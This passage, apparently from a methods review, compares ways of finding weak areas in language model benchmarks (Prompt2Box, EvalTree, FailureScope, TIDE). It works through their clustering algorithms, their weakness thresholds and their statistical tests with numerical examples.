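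On average, two of the four annotators gave the same answer 45.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Most of the disagreements were mild. At least three annotators agreed on 52% of the pairs, and on another 26% they split evenly between "equal" and one of the prompts. They split evenly between the two prompts only once. GPT-5.1-mini matched the combined human judgment on 56.3% of the pairs, a figure probably lowered by the lack of an "equal" option in its instructions.

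The definition causes some of the trouble. If one prompt is another plus a constraint, nearly everyone can say which is more specific. But many of the pairs had no such relation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether writing an article is more specific than writing an essay. In the example from the annotators' instructions, a request for four descriptions of a painting that has a mountain, a blue sky and a tree counts as more specific than a request to name the three primary colors of light, because it has more conditions. But the question about colors has only one correct answer, while countless descriptions would satisfy the other request, so ranking them by the size of the set of valid answers reverses the order. Every prompt has a box volume, but comparing the volumes of two unrelated prompts may not mean much.

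The study also compared the human judgments with cluster trees, assuming that more specific prompts should sit deeper. The box tree matched the human judgments on 66.2% of pairs and the vector tree on 37.2%. That gap probably overstates the difference between the trees. Nothing in a vector tree makes deeper prompts more specific, so in the comparison with GPT-5.1-mini, Bhuiya and colleagues scored the vector tree in whichever direction gave higher agreement. They don't mention doing this for the human comparison. Reversing the vector tree could raise its agreement to as much as 62.8%, which would be indistinguishable from 66.2% with only 50 pairs.

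### Whether more constraints make a prompt harder

*Prompt2Box* assumes that specific prompts are harder because fewer answers satisfy them. Bhuiya and colleagues cite FollowBench, among others, in support, but its evidence is limited. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) points out that FollowBench's mixed set has only 17 samples for each number of constraints, and that models sometimes do better with more constraints than with fewer. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) adds that in several benchmarks, including FollowBench, the task also gets harder as constraints are added, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of constraints.

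Better controlled experiments support the assumption. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints that a program could check, keeping the average difficulty of each constraint the same. With *k* constraints, the chance of satisfying any one of them was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

When prompts had eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Most of that gap arises because failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chances of satisfying each one multiply. How much harder a prompt with many constraints looks therefore depends on the scoring. As constraints are added, scores fall steeply if a pass requires meeting every one, and more gently if the grade gives partial credit, as a judge's grade may.

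*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in conversations. Most models' pass rates with three constraints were only about a third of their pass rates with one. Conversation length, which ranged from four to ten turns, made no detectable difference. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that adding constraints made models worse at the underlying task, while lengthening the instructions without adding constraints had a negligible effect. This may be why box volume tracks scores better than prompt length does.

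The number of constraints is only part of what makes a prompt hard. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) asked models to write documents with constraints on each section. On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 between the lightest and heaviest loads, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.71 to 0.47. When the constraints applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored about 0.71, even though those prompts had roughly a tenth as many constraints. The kind of constraint also matters. In *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, the pass rate fell from 57% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, but Gemini 3 Pro did better with five than with four because the prompts with four happened to contain harder kinds. The *Prompt2Box* results come from 17 models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so specificity may explain less about the failures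 of current frontier models.

Extra detail in a prompt sometimes makes a task easier. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) tested models on 30 reasoning tasks, each in vague, moderate and detailed versions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 on the vague versions to 0.83 on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 0.34 to 0.68. The task set is small and GPT-4 generated it without human checks, but *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) found a similar effect in programming, where stating the input and output formats and the edge cases helped most. Other results are mixed. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports a case in which removing an important constraint led to correct code, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2026) found that spelling out every requirement did not consistently help.

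These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments made prompts more specific in different ways. Each constraint added in Vasileva's experiment gave the answer another check it could fail. The added detail in Kim's experiment left the correct answer unchanged and helped the model reach it. Bhuiya and colleagues exclude underspecified prompts from their argument for this reason. A developer who clusters real user requests will have many such prompts, and a large box with a low score may mean only that users left out something the model needed.

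Where the assumption holds, boxes can show whether a low score comes from a weak topic or a demanding prompt. Bhuiya and colleagues drew the boxes for Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on a two-dimensional map that roughly preserves their sizes and overlaps. The larger model did better across much of the map, but both models scored low in one region of mostly multilingual prompts, which suggests a weak topic. Elsewhere, small low-scoring boxes were scattered among large high-scoring ones, which suggests that the larger model could handle the topic but not some of the most demanding requests. However, each of those small boxes represents a single prompt, so its low score could also be due to chance.

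## Grouping questions into clusters and trees

An embedding gives every question a position, and a clustering algorithm then sorts the questions into groups. Two algorithms can divide the same points differently. EvalTree repeatedly splits the whole benchmark into smaller groups, while *Prompt2Box* builds groups by repeatedly merging, starting from single prompts. *FailureScope* finds regions where questions lie close together. TIDE has a language model suggest ways to divide the questions, then uses the evaluated models' scores to choose one.

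### Dividing with K-means

K-means takes a set of points and a number k, and returns k groups. It places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, and moves each center to the average position of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The groups tend to be compact, and they can depend on where the centers started.

K-means requires choosing the number of clusters, k, but nobody knows in advance how many skills a benchmark tests. Zeng and colleagues therefore run K-means on the embedded skill phrases with every k from 2 to 10 and keep the result with the highest average silhouette. A question's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other questions in its cluster and b is its average distance to the questions in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is around 0 for a question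 on the boundary between clusters and negative, as low as −1, for one closer to another cluster than to its own. A question alone in its cluster gets 0.

Suppose six questions lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. With k = 2, K-means groups them into {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13}. The question at 1 is on average 1.5 away from the rest of its group and 11 away from the other group, so its silhouette is (11 − 1.5) / 11 = 0.86. The average silhouette over all six questions is 0.87. With k = 3, K-means must split one of these groups, for instance into {1, 2} and {3}, and the average falls to 0.51, so EvalTree would keep the two groups.

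It then repeats the search inside each group and its subgroups, stopping in a group when no value of k gives a positive average silhouette. Each question in that group then becomes a separate leaf directly below the group's node. A node in the resulting cluster tree can have two to ten children, or more where the division stops.

This stopping rule is lenient. Three questions at 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced and have no natural break, but splitting them into {1, 2} and {3} gives silhouettes of 0.5, 0 and 0. The average is 0.17, so EvalTree would split them. A pair of questions can't be scored, because the function EvalTree uses, scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, requires fewer clusters than points. Many of the small nodes near the bottom of a tree may therefore reflect arbitrary splits rather than real differences in skill.

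Zeng and colleagues also use the default K-means settings in scikit-learn, a Python library. These settings choose the starting centers at random, so two runs can produce different trees unless they use the same random seed. A difference near the top of the tree affects everything below it, because two questions placed in different branches stay separated in all later splits.

### Merging from the bottom up

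Bottom-up clustering starts with every question as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, using a rule to choose each pair, until only one remains. It doesn't require a value of k.

Ward linkage, a standard rule for vectors, merges the pair that least increases the total squared distance between questions and the centers of their clusters. If clusters A and B hold n_A and n_B questions and their centers are a distance d apart, the increase is

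n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B) · d²

This is ½ × 4 = 2 for two single questions at a distance of 2, and 5 × 4 = 20 for two clusters of ten questions whose centers are the same distance apart. Ward linkage therefore tends to form many small clusters before joining large ones.

Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so a tree of 500 prompts takes 499 merges and contains 499 clusters of two or more prompts. The sizes of those clusters depend on the order of the merges. Eight prompts might merge into four pairs, then two groups of four, then one group of eight. Or they might form a chain, with one prompt joining the same cluster at each step. Both trees have seven clusters, but the first has three with at least four prompts and the second has five. The shape of a tree therefore affects how many large clusters there are to check for weaknesses, regardless of how models score on the prompts.

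Bhuiya and colleagues use Ward linkage for their vector baseline and a different rule for boxes. They represent a merged cluster by the smallest box that encloses both of its parts, and choose the next merge by how much empty space this adds:

d(A, B) = Vol(enclosing box) − Vol(A∪B)

The volume of the union is Vol(A) + Vol(B) − Vol(A∩B), which avoids counting the overlap twice. For the invented boxes in the robot example, the distances are:

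| Pair | Enclosing area | Area of union | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (romantic robot adventure) and B (robot adventure) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A and D (romantic story) | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| B and D | 84 | 74 | 10 |

A merges with B at a cost of 0 because B's box already contains A. D joins them in the second merge, at a cost of 10.

The main text describes the rule differently, as merging the two boxes whose enclosing box is smallest. The two versions usually agree, because with so many dimensions, an enclosing box even slightly longer than the boxes inside it has a far greater volume, and subtracting the volume of their union hardly changes the result. They disagree when one box contains another. If a huge box for "write a story" contains A, under the formula they can merge immediately, but under the main text's version they would merge only after almost everything else had joined. It matters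 which version the code uses, because boxes are meant to capture containment.

Both versions measure volume in absolute terms, which favors merging small boxes. For example, enclosing two squares with sides of 1 and a gap of 2 between them adds an area of 2. Enclosing two squares with sides of 20, one shifted by 2 in each direction, adds 8, even though 81% of each lies inside the other. The small squares merge first, although they don't touch and the large ones are nearly the same. The merging rule is therefore part of the reason specific prompts tend to merge early and end up deep in the tree. This helps explain why GPT-5.1-mini's judgments of which prompt was more specific agreed with depth 68.3% of the time in the box trees, compared with 52.7% in the vector trees.

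Bhuiya and colleagues also checked whether prompts under the same immediate parent had similar scores. In the box trees, the average score difference between these neighbors was 12.9% smaller than between random prompts, compared with 9.3% smaller in the vector trees. This advantage for boxes is modest, and it could come from either the embedding or the merging rule, since the box trees differ in both. The same is true of the 13.5% gain in weak clusters. Building a tree with Ward linkage on the centers of the boxes would help separate the two effects.

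Zeng and colleagues did compare two ways of building a tree from the same embeddings. They replaced recursive K-means with average linkage, which merges the two clusters whose questions are closest on average. They object that such a tree always splits in two, even where a skill has five natural parts, and that it sometimes puts very few questions on one side of the first split. To see whether this mattered, they trained models on synthetic problems aimed at the weaknesses from each tree:

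| Accuracy after training | MATH | DS-1000 (data science code) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Weaknesses from recursive K-means | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| Weaknesses from average linkage | 52.9% | 33.4% |

K-means clearly outperforms average linkage on DS-1000. On MATH, average linkage leads by half a point, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Zeng and colleagues conclude from these and other comparisons that recursive K-means is better, but the choice seems to matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

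### Finding dense regions with HDBSCAN

K-means and bottom-up merging place every question in a cluster, including questions that resemble nothing else in the benchmark. HDBSCAN can leave such questions out. It treats a cluster as a region where points are packed more densely than in the surrounding area, and it doesn't need to be given the number of clusters in advance.

*FailureScope* applies it to vectors that combine each question's text and pass/fail record, after compressing them with UMAP. UMAP is designed to keep each question near its closest neighbors, in this case 15, but preserves long distances less faithfully.

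HDBSCAN then measures the distance from each question to its kth-nearest neighbor, where k is five in this case. If that distance is large, the question lies in a sparse region, and the algorithm treats all its links to other questions as long. In effect, HDBSCAN links all the questions together and then cuts the links one by one, longest first, so that the questions gradually separate into pieces. A piece with fewer than ten questions, the minimum cluster size in *FailureScope*, is too small to form a cluster, so its questions drop out. From the remaining pieces, HDBSCAN keeps those that hold together over the widest range of cuts.

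The output is a list of clusters and a set of unassigned questions, which made up 3.0% of the questions in the main study and about 26% in the study of conversations. Leaving these unusual questions out keeps them from diluting a cluster's average. But a model's failures on them don't count toward any cluster, so a weakness that few questions test can disappear from the results.

Raising the minimum cluster size from 5 to 30 in the first stage of clustering reduced the number of clusters only from ten to seven. *FailureScope* states that the silhouette score guided its choice of 10, but sizes from 15 to 25 scored higher (0.095, compared with 0.082 for 10). An appendix instead calls 10 a conservative choice. The silhouette score is also a doubtful guide here because it rewards compact, rounded clusters, while HDBSCAN can find long or curved ones.

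The paper does not make clear how the nine clusters from the first stage become 25. The only subdivision it describes splits a cluster of 278 questions in two, which would make ten. The pseudocode also compresses the vectors with PCA, a simpler linear method, while the main text specifies UMAP. The cluster counts may come from different versions of the pipeline.

### Choosing a split by the models' scores

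Chen and colleagues build their tree from the top down, but without an embedding. At each node, GPT-5.2 reads up to 1,000 questions at a time with their reference answers and proposes ways to divide them, ten by default. One proposal might divide the questions by subject, another by the number of reasoning steps. Each proposal has two to five groups with written descriptions. GPT-5.2 then assigns every question to a group under every proposal. Chen and colleagues build each tree from 1,500 questions, so the first split alone takes 15,000 classifications.

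The scores enter only when TIDE compares the proposals. Let B be the questions in the node, B_k the questions in group k, and w_k that group's share of B. V(B) is the variance of a model's scores on B, averaged over the models. The within-model gain is the drop in this variance:

within = V(B) − Σ w_k · V(B_k)

The within-model gain of a split is large when each model does consistently well or badly inside a group. It also equals the variance of a model's group averages around its overall average, averaged over the models, so it is large when the models do much better on some groups than on others.

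S(B) is the variance across models of their average scores on B. The between-model gain is the increase in this variance:

between = Σ w_k · S(B_k) − S(B)

This is large when the models' averages are further apart inside the groups than on the questions as a whole. TIDE gives the two gains equal weight by default. It then multiplies the result by a balance term, the size of the smallest group divided by the size it would have if all the groups were equal. The balance term lowers the result for splits with small groups, whose averages can be extreme by chance.

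Here is an invented example with 400 questions and two models, X and Y, that each answer half of them correctly:

| Proposed split | Group sizes | X | Y | Within | Between | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law or economics | 200, 200 | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Few or many steps | 200, 200 | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Contract law or the rest | 100, 300 | 95%, 35% | 5%, 65% | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.5 | 0.034 |

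The first split scores highest because it shows where each model is weak and how the two models differ. The second finds questions that are hard for both models, so it scores only on the within-model gain. The third would rank second without the balance term, which penalizes its uneven groups and puts it last. In an ablation, removing the balance term reduced the correlation between the rankings of weak groups on the original and held-out questions from 0.94 to 0.55.

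TIDE rejects any split that would leave fewer than 100 questions in a group, and stops at a depth of ten or when no proposal has a final score of at least 0.001. That minimum score is easy to reach by chance. Suppose a proposal divides 500 questions into five equal groups that are unrelated to difficulty, and the models answer half of the questions correctly. Their scores will still differ by a few points from group to group, which gives an expected within-model gain of about 0.002. Half of that is about 0.001, and the between-model gain cannot be negative. TIDE also takes the best of ten proposals, so some splits may fit noise even when their descriptions make sense.

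The minimum of 100 questions per group matters more, because it limits a tree of 1,500 questions to fifteen final groups, whereas EvalTree and bottom-up merging continue down to single questions. But the contrasts that Chen and colleagues highlight seem to come from smaller groups, so the trees behind them may have had a lower minimum. The contract law scores fit a group of eighteen questions, and the anatomy scores of 61.9% and 81.0% fit a group of twenty-one. Groups of about 100 could produce some of these percentages too, but it would be a coincidence for so many to match small groups.

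### Flat partitions and trees

*FailureScope* groups questions into flat clusters, with each question in one cluster or none. HDBSCAN builds a hierarchy of clusters, but *FailureScope* uses only the ones selected from it. The 20 categories that Zeng and colleagues used for QualEval are also flat, but each question belongs to two of them.

Like ready-made subject labels, a flat partition fixes the level of detail before anyone knows how broad a model's weaknesses are. No single number of categories suits both a model that fails at one technique for polynomials and a model that is bad at algebra in general.

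Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated model to which they gave ten weaknesses. Its chance of solving a MATH question was 70%, multiplied by 0.2 for each weakness the question involved. One weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree reported a weakness that named Vieta's formulas. QualEval's closest match was "Solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations, including factoring and roots".

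When EvalTree and QualEval each reported ten weaknesses, EvalTree had a precision of 71% and QualEval 35%. Precision here is the share of problems testing a reported weakness that also involved a planted one, averaged over the reported weaknesses. QualEval covered almost all of the problems with planted weaknesses, compared with 81% for EvalTree, but it did so with categories so broad that they also included many problems the simulated model had no special trouble with.

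A tree keeps both the broad clusters and the narrower ones inside them, so researchers can choose which level to report after scoring the models. They still need a rule for choosing, for example, whether to flag algebra or one of its parts. The tree lets them adjust only the level of detail, not the basis for grouping. If the first split is by subject, questions from different subjects that share an output format end up in different branches, and only the top node contains them all.

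### How stable the clusters are

A weak cluster is of little use if it disappears when someone reruns the same algorithm. *FailureScope* reports one rerun, in which the number of clusters fell from 25 to 23, the silhouette score rose from 0.119 to 0.140, and the share of unassigned questions fell from 3.0% to 2.4% (30 questions).

The paper attributes the difference to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to its random seed. This is puzzling, because HDBSCAN has no random starting point and the paper says the seed was fixed for every random step. A change in the UMAP output, perhaps from a different software version, seems more likely. Whatever the cause, a developer who planned to collect training data for each cluster would have had a different list of clusters.

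A second test was more reassuring. *FailureScope* resampled the questions 50 times, clustered each sample, and measured how closely the clusterings agreed on which pairs of questions belong together. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.99, where 1 means identical clusterings and about 0 means chance agreement.

This figure can hide changes in small clusters, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a cluster's size. A cluster of 278 questions contains 38,503 pairs, while a cluster of ten contains 45. Several small clusters could merge or disappear with almost no effect on the index, and a small cluster may be the specific weakness a developer is looking for. The test also kept the 18-model embedding fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different set of models.

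*FailureScope* ran its permutation test with the cluster labels from this rerun, shuffling each model's results while keeping the labels fixed. The average silhouette over the shuffles was −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011, compared with 0.140 for the real data.

Much of the large gap could come from using labels fitted to the real results. Data with no clusters would probably pass this test too. If K-means divides evenly scattered points into compact groups, the silhouette is positive, as it was for the three evenly spaced questions. Shuffling the coordinates while keeping the labels then spreads each group across the whole space, so the silhouette drops sharply.

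When the cluster labels are meaningless, the silhouette tends to fall below zero. Each question is then about as far from its own cluster as from any other. But the silhouette compares the distance to its own cluster with the distance to the nearest of the 22 others, and the smallest of 22 similar distances will usually be lower than the distance to its own cluster. The average of −0.085 is therefore roughly what one would expect from meaningless labels, and it doesn't help much in judging how unusual a silhouette of 0.140 is.

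A fairer test would rerun UMAP and HDBSCAN on every shuffled dataset and compare the best silhouette from each with 0.140. *FailureScope* rules this out because repeating the clustering 1,000 times would take up most of the experimental budget. A hundred repetitions would have been enough to show whether shuffled data often produces clusters that score as well.

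## Deciding when a cluster counts as weak

To count as weak, a cluster must hold enough questions and have a low enough average score. The main methods set these two limits differently:

| Method | Score cut-off | Statistical test | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt2Box* | Roughly the 25th percentile of the scores | None | 2 or more, varied |
| EvalTree | A level τ that the user chooses | Binomial test at 5% | 5 |
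| TIDE | The model's own overall average | Exact binomial interval at 5% | 100 |
| *FailureScope* | A failure rate of 50% | None | 10 |

### Percentile, fixed level or own average

*Prompt2Box* counts a cluster as weak if its average score is no higher than "the closest integer score below the 25th percentile". This cut-off is relative to the other scores, so up to about a quarter of the prompts will usually fall at or below it however good the answers are. A cluster can therefore count as weak even if most users would be happy with its answers.

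The rounding can have a large effect. Suppose a judge gives whole-number grades to 100 prompts, and 10 get 5 or less, 20 get 6 and 70 get 7 or more. The 25th percentile is 6. With a cut-off of 6, 30 prompts would individually meet it. If "below" means strictly below, the cut-off is 5 and only 10 would. Bhuiya and colleagues do not specify in their definition which meaning they intend.

EvalTree uses a fixed cut-off τ, such as 50% accuracy. This suits someone who needs a certain standard, such as a company that won't deploy an AI tutor whose accuracy is below 80% on any topic. Zeng and colleagues suggest a higher τ for finding general areas to improve and a lower one for finding extreme failures.

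A fixed failure-rate threshold is only meaningful if the questions are a fair sample of the topic. *FailureScope* sets its threshold at 50%, but it keeps only questions that at least one of four leading models failed. Suppose one of those models fails 20 of 100 questions on a topic, and the other three fail 10 more between them. Only those 30 questions stay in the dataset, so the first model's failure rate on the topic rises from 20% to 67%, which is above the threshold.

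TIDE compares a model's score on each cluster with the same model's average on the whole benchmark. Grok 4.20 averaged 95.6% on BBQ, a test of social bias, so a cluster of 100 BBQ questions on which it scored 90% would count as weak. For a model that averaged 30%, a cluster at 35% would not count as weak, although the model would be failing most of the questions in it. This cut-off is useful for deciding where to improve a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is good enough for a task.

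### Luck in small clusters, dilution in large ones

If a model has a true accuracy of p on some kind of question, its average on n such questions varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 18 percentage points for a cluster of 5 questions, 9 for 20 and 4 for 100. The model will get at most two of five questions right about 6% of the time, so about a dozen of 200 five-question clusters would score 40% or less by chance. A 20-question cluster would score that low only about once in 10,000 tries.

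The size threshold screens out these accidents. *Prompt2Box* has no statistical test, so it depends entirely on this threshold. If 500 prompts are paired at random and a quarter of them score at or below the cut-off, about 16 of the 250 pairs will contain two such prompts and count as weak clusters at a size threshold of two. Bhuiya and colleagues partly address this by repeating the count at larger size thresholds.

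Raising the threshold can hide a narrow weakness, because a large cluster averages its low scores with higher ones. Suppose a model gets 30% on 20 questions about contour integrals and 80% on the other 180 questions in the cluster. Its average for the cluster is 75%, only slightly below its score on the other 180 questions.

A statistical test removes the need to choose one size for every case, because a small cluster must have a lower average than a large one to count as weak. Researchers used such tests to find weak groups before language models became common. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) tested groups of examples for significantly poor performance, and *FreaAI* (2021) noted that the larger of two groups with the same accuracy is more significant. A larger group can be more significant even when its accuracy is slightly better. *FreaAI* treats this as an advantage,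 because small groups are more likely to be accidents of the data. However, a developer who sorts clusters by p-value will tend to see broad, mild weaknesses above narrow, severe ones.

### EvalTree's extraction algorithm

EvalTree tests whether a node's accuracy is significantly below τ. If the model got c of the node's n questions right, the p-value is the chance of getting c or fewer right with a true accuracy of exactly τ:

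p = Σ C(n, i) · τ^i · (1 − τ)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to c

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The node passes the test, meaning that it looks weak, if p is below 0.05. EvalTree then selects the nodes to report:

1. It tests every node in the tree.
2. Starting from the top, it extracts a node if the node has at least 5 questions, passes the test, and has no direct child of 20 or more questions that fails to pass.
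3. If it extracts a node, it reports that node's description and ignores everything below it. Otherwise, it repeats step 2 for each child.

The extracted nodes therefore never overlap. The condition on children is meant to keep the reported weaknesses from being too broad.

With five questions and τ = 0.5, the chance of getting all five wrong is 0.5⁵ = 0.031, so a node with no correct answers passes. With τ = 0.4, the chance is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and no result on five questions can pass. The next table shows the most correct answers a node can have and still pass at τ = 0.6:

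| Questions in node | Most correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50 | 23 | 46% |
| 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 500 | 281 | 56% |

Accuracy on a node of 20 questions must be 25 points below τ for the node to count as weak, while on a node of 500 it needs to be only about 4 points below. Small nodes therefore count as weak only if the model does extremely badly on them. Even a model with a true accuracy of 20% would get all five questions in a node wrong only a third of the time.

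The condition on children could hide a real weakness. Suppose a node of 100 questions has five children of 20, and the model gets 8 right in each. The node's accuracy is 40%, and at τ = 0.6 the chance of a result this low is below 1 in 10,000. But 8 of 20 has a p-value of 0.057, so none of the children passes. EvalTree doesn't extract the children, and it doesn't extract the parent because its children haven't passed. It reports nothing for this branch unless some smaller group further down passes. The algorithm treats a child that just misses significance the same as one on which the model does well.

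The opposite problem can arise because the condition ignores children with fewer than 20 questions. If a node has three children of 15 questions each, with 2, 2 and 15 correct, its total of 19 out of 45 passes at τ = 0.6. EvalTree would then report the whole node as weak, including the child on which the model answered every question correctly. A developer could check for both problems by looking at the children's scores before acting on the report.

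### Counting the same question twice

For open-ended requests, EvalTree uses win rates instead of accuracy. A language model judges which of two models gave the better answer, then judges again with the answers in the opposite order, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The test counts both verdicts, so its sample size is twice the number of questions.

Judging each comparison in both orders is sensible, but the second verdict does not add a new question to the sample. Suppose a model wins 7 of 20 comparisons and the judge gives the same verdicts in both orders. At τ = 0.5, this result has a p-value of 0.13, which is not significant. If both verdicts are counted, it becomes 14 wins out of 40, with a p-value of 0.04, which is significant.

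*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to treat repeated runs as independent. In its example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, doing so gives a standard error of 0.025, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks gives 0.073. More runs measure performance on those 20 tasks more precisely, but they can't show how the system would do on other tasks. EvalTree could avoid the problem by averaging the two verdicts for each question and testing those averages.

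### TIDE's exact intervals

TIDE calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval (a range of plausible accuracies) for each group and counts the group as weak if the top of the interval is below the model's overall average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that checking whether an interval contains a value is equivalent to a significance test against that value. TIDE's rule is therefore equivalent to EvalTree's binomial test with τ set to the model's own average. TIDE's rule is stricter if it uses the usual two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, because p must then be below 0.025.

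GPT-5.4 averaged 85.19% on MMLU-Pro, so TIDE would count a group of 100 questions as weak if the model got at most 77 right, a drop of about eight points. Groups must have at least 100 questions. TIDE would miss the contour integrals in the earlier example, where accuracy was 75% on 200 questions and 80% overall, because the p-value for that group is about 0.05, which is too high to count as weak.

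The same test helps interpret the contrasts that Chen and colleagues highlight, if those groups are as small as their percentages suggest. GPT-5.4's 61.9% on anatomy fits 13 correct answers out of 21, which has a p-value of about 0.008 against its overall average and would count as a weakness. Claude Opus 4.6's 77.8% on contract law fits 14 out of 18, which has a p-value of about 0.23 against its average of 86.19%, so the shortfall could easily be luck. GPT-5.4's 83.3% on microeconomic markets is barely below its own average, and the contrast there comes from Opus answering every question correctly.

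Chen and colleagues' tree for HLE-Verified, a set of very difficult questions, is further evidence that TIDE did not always use the minimum of 100 questions per group. The tree has 27 final groups, which would need at least 2,700 questions under that minimum, while the trees in the main experiments used 1,500. One group has an accuracy of 0% and another has 100%, which is much more likely with a handful of questions than with a hundred. The interval still gives some protection against counting a small group as weak by chance. For 0 correct out of 5, its upper end is 52%, so the group would count as weak only if the model's overall average were higher than that.

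To compare several models, TIDE looks for groups where the accuracy gap between the best and worst model is significantly larger than on the whole benchmark. It is unclear how this test works, because a Clopper-Pearson interval describes a single accuracy, not the gap between the highest and lowest of several.

### Error bars for small evaluation sets

The usual error bar on a benchmark score relies on the normal approximation, which puts 95% of results within 1.96 standard errors of the average. This approximation works well for thousands of questions but not for small clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies perfect certainty.

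They recommend either a Wilson interval, which is an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Both were close to the intended 95% even with few questions. The table gives 95% intervals for two small clusters:

| Method | 0 of 5 correct | 7 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 14% to 56% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 18% to 57% |
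| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 52% | 15% to 59% |

Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be on average, so TIDE will miss some weaknesses that a Wilson interval would detect. But it will also raise fewer false alarms, which is an advantage when there are many clusters to test.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail results on fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, whereas EvalTree's minimum is five. EvalTree's exact test is still valid with five questions, but as the earlier example showed, it has little chance of detecting even a severe weakness.

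None of these intervals corrects for a biased judge. When a language model grades the answers, its errors may follow a pattern, such as scoring long answers too high. Clusters of requests for short answers would then look weak, and adding questions would only make the false result more statistically significant. A judge that usually agrees with people can still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers and using their grades to estimate and correct the judge's bias. A developer could do this for any cluster important enough to justify collecting training data.

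### Hundreds of tests in one tree

Testing each cluster at the 5% level can wrongly flag up to one in twenty of the clusters that are not weak, or 15 out of 300. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that false positives are a problem even with far fewer tests. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. If the models are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. In the paper's simulation, where the tests were not independent, the chance was about 19%.

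Clusters in a tree are not independent either, because a parent contains all the questions in its children. Suppose the model gets 7 of 20 questions right in a child and 3 of the other 5 in its parent. At τ = 0.6, the child counts as weak with a p-value of 0.02, and the parent, with 10 of 25 right, counts as weak with a p-value of 0.03. Both results rest mostly on the same 20 questions. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of false flags, but it makes them occur together, so one tree may have none while another has several along the same branch.

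EvalTree tests every node without correcting for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave any adjustment to the choice of the accuracy threshold τ. How well that works depends on how far τ is below the model's usual accuracy. Their MATH tree has 4,000 questions, enough for up to 800 separate nodes of five. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 75% on every kind of question, and so has no weak areas. With τ = 0.75, a node of five is flagged as weak if the model answers at most one question correctly, which would happen by chance in about 12 of the 800 nodes. With τ = 0.5, a node is flagged only if the model answers none correctly, and we would expect fewer than one false flag.

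A low τ therefore prevents false flags but also hides moderate weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on a topic is 40% and the node has 20 questions, the chance of detecting the weakness is 94% with τ = 0.75 but only 13% with τ = 0.5. The user also can't tell how many of the reported weaknesses are likely to be false, because the test's 5% level applies to each node separately.

Zeng and colleagues tested τ on held-out questions. They placed each one in the tree by following the nearest cluster center at every level, then measured accuracy on the questions that landed in weak nodes. This accuracy generally stayed below τ and fell as they lowered τ, which supports using τ to control how strict the definition of a weakness is. But they pooled the questions from all the weak nodes, so a few large, real weaknesses could hide many small false ones.

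TIDE can falsely flag fewer groups, since a tree with at most 15 final groups has at most 28 nodes below the top. If each node had a 2.5% chance of being falsely flagged, there would be fewer than one false flag on average. The true figure is probably higher, because TIDE chooses each split partly by how much the scores differ between groups, then tests the groups on the same scores. EvalTree avoids this problem by building its tree without the scores.

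### Limiting the share of false flags

The simplest correction for multiple tests, called Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 nodes, each p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. At τ = 0.5, a node would then need at least 12 questions to count as weak, even if the model got them all wrong.

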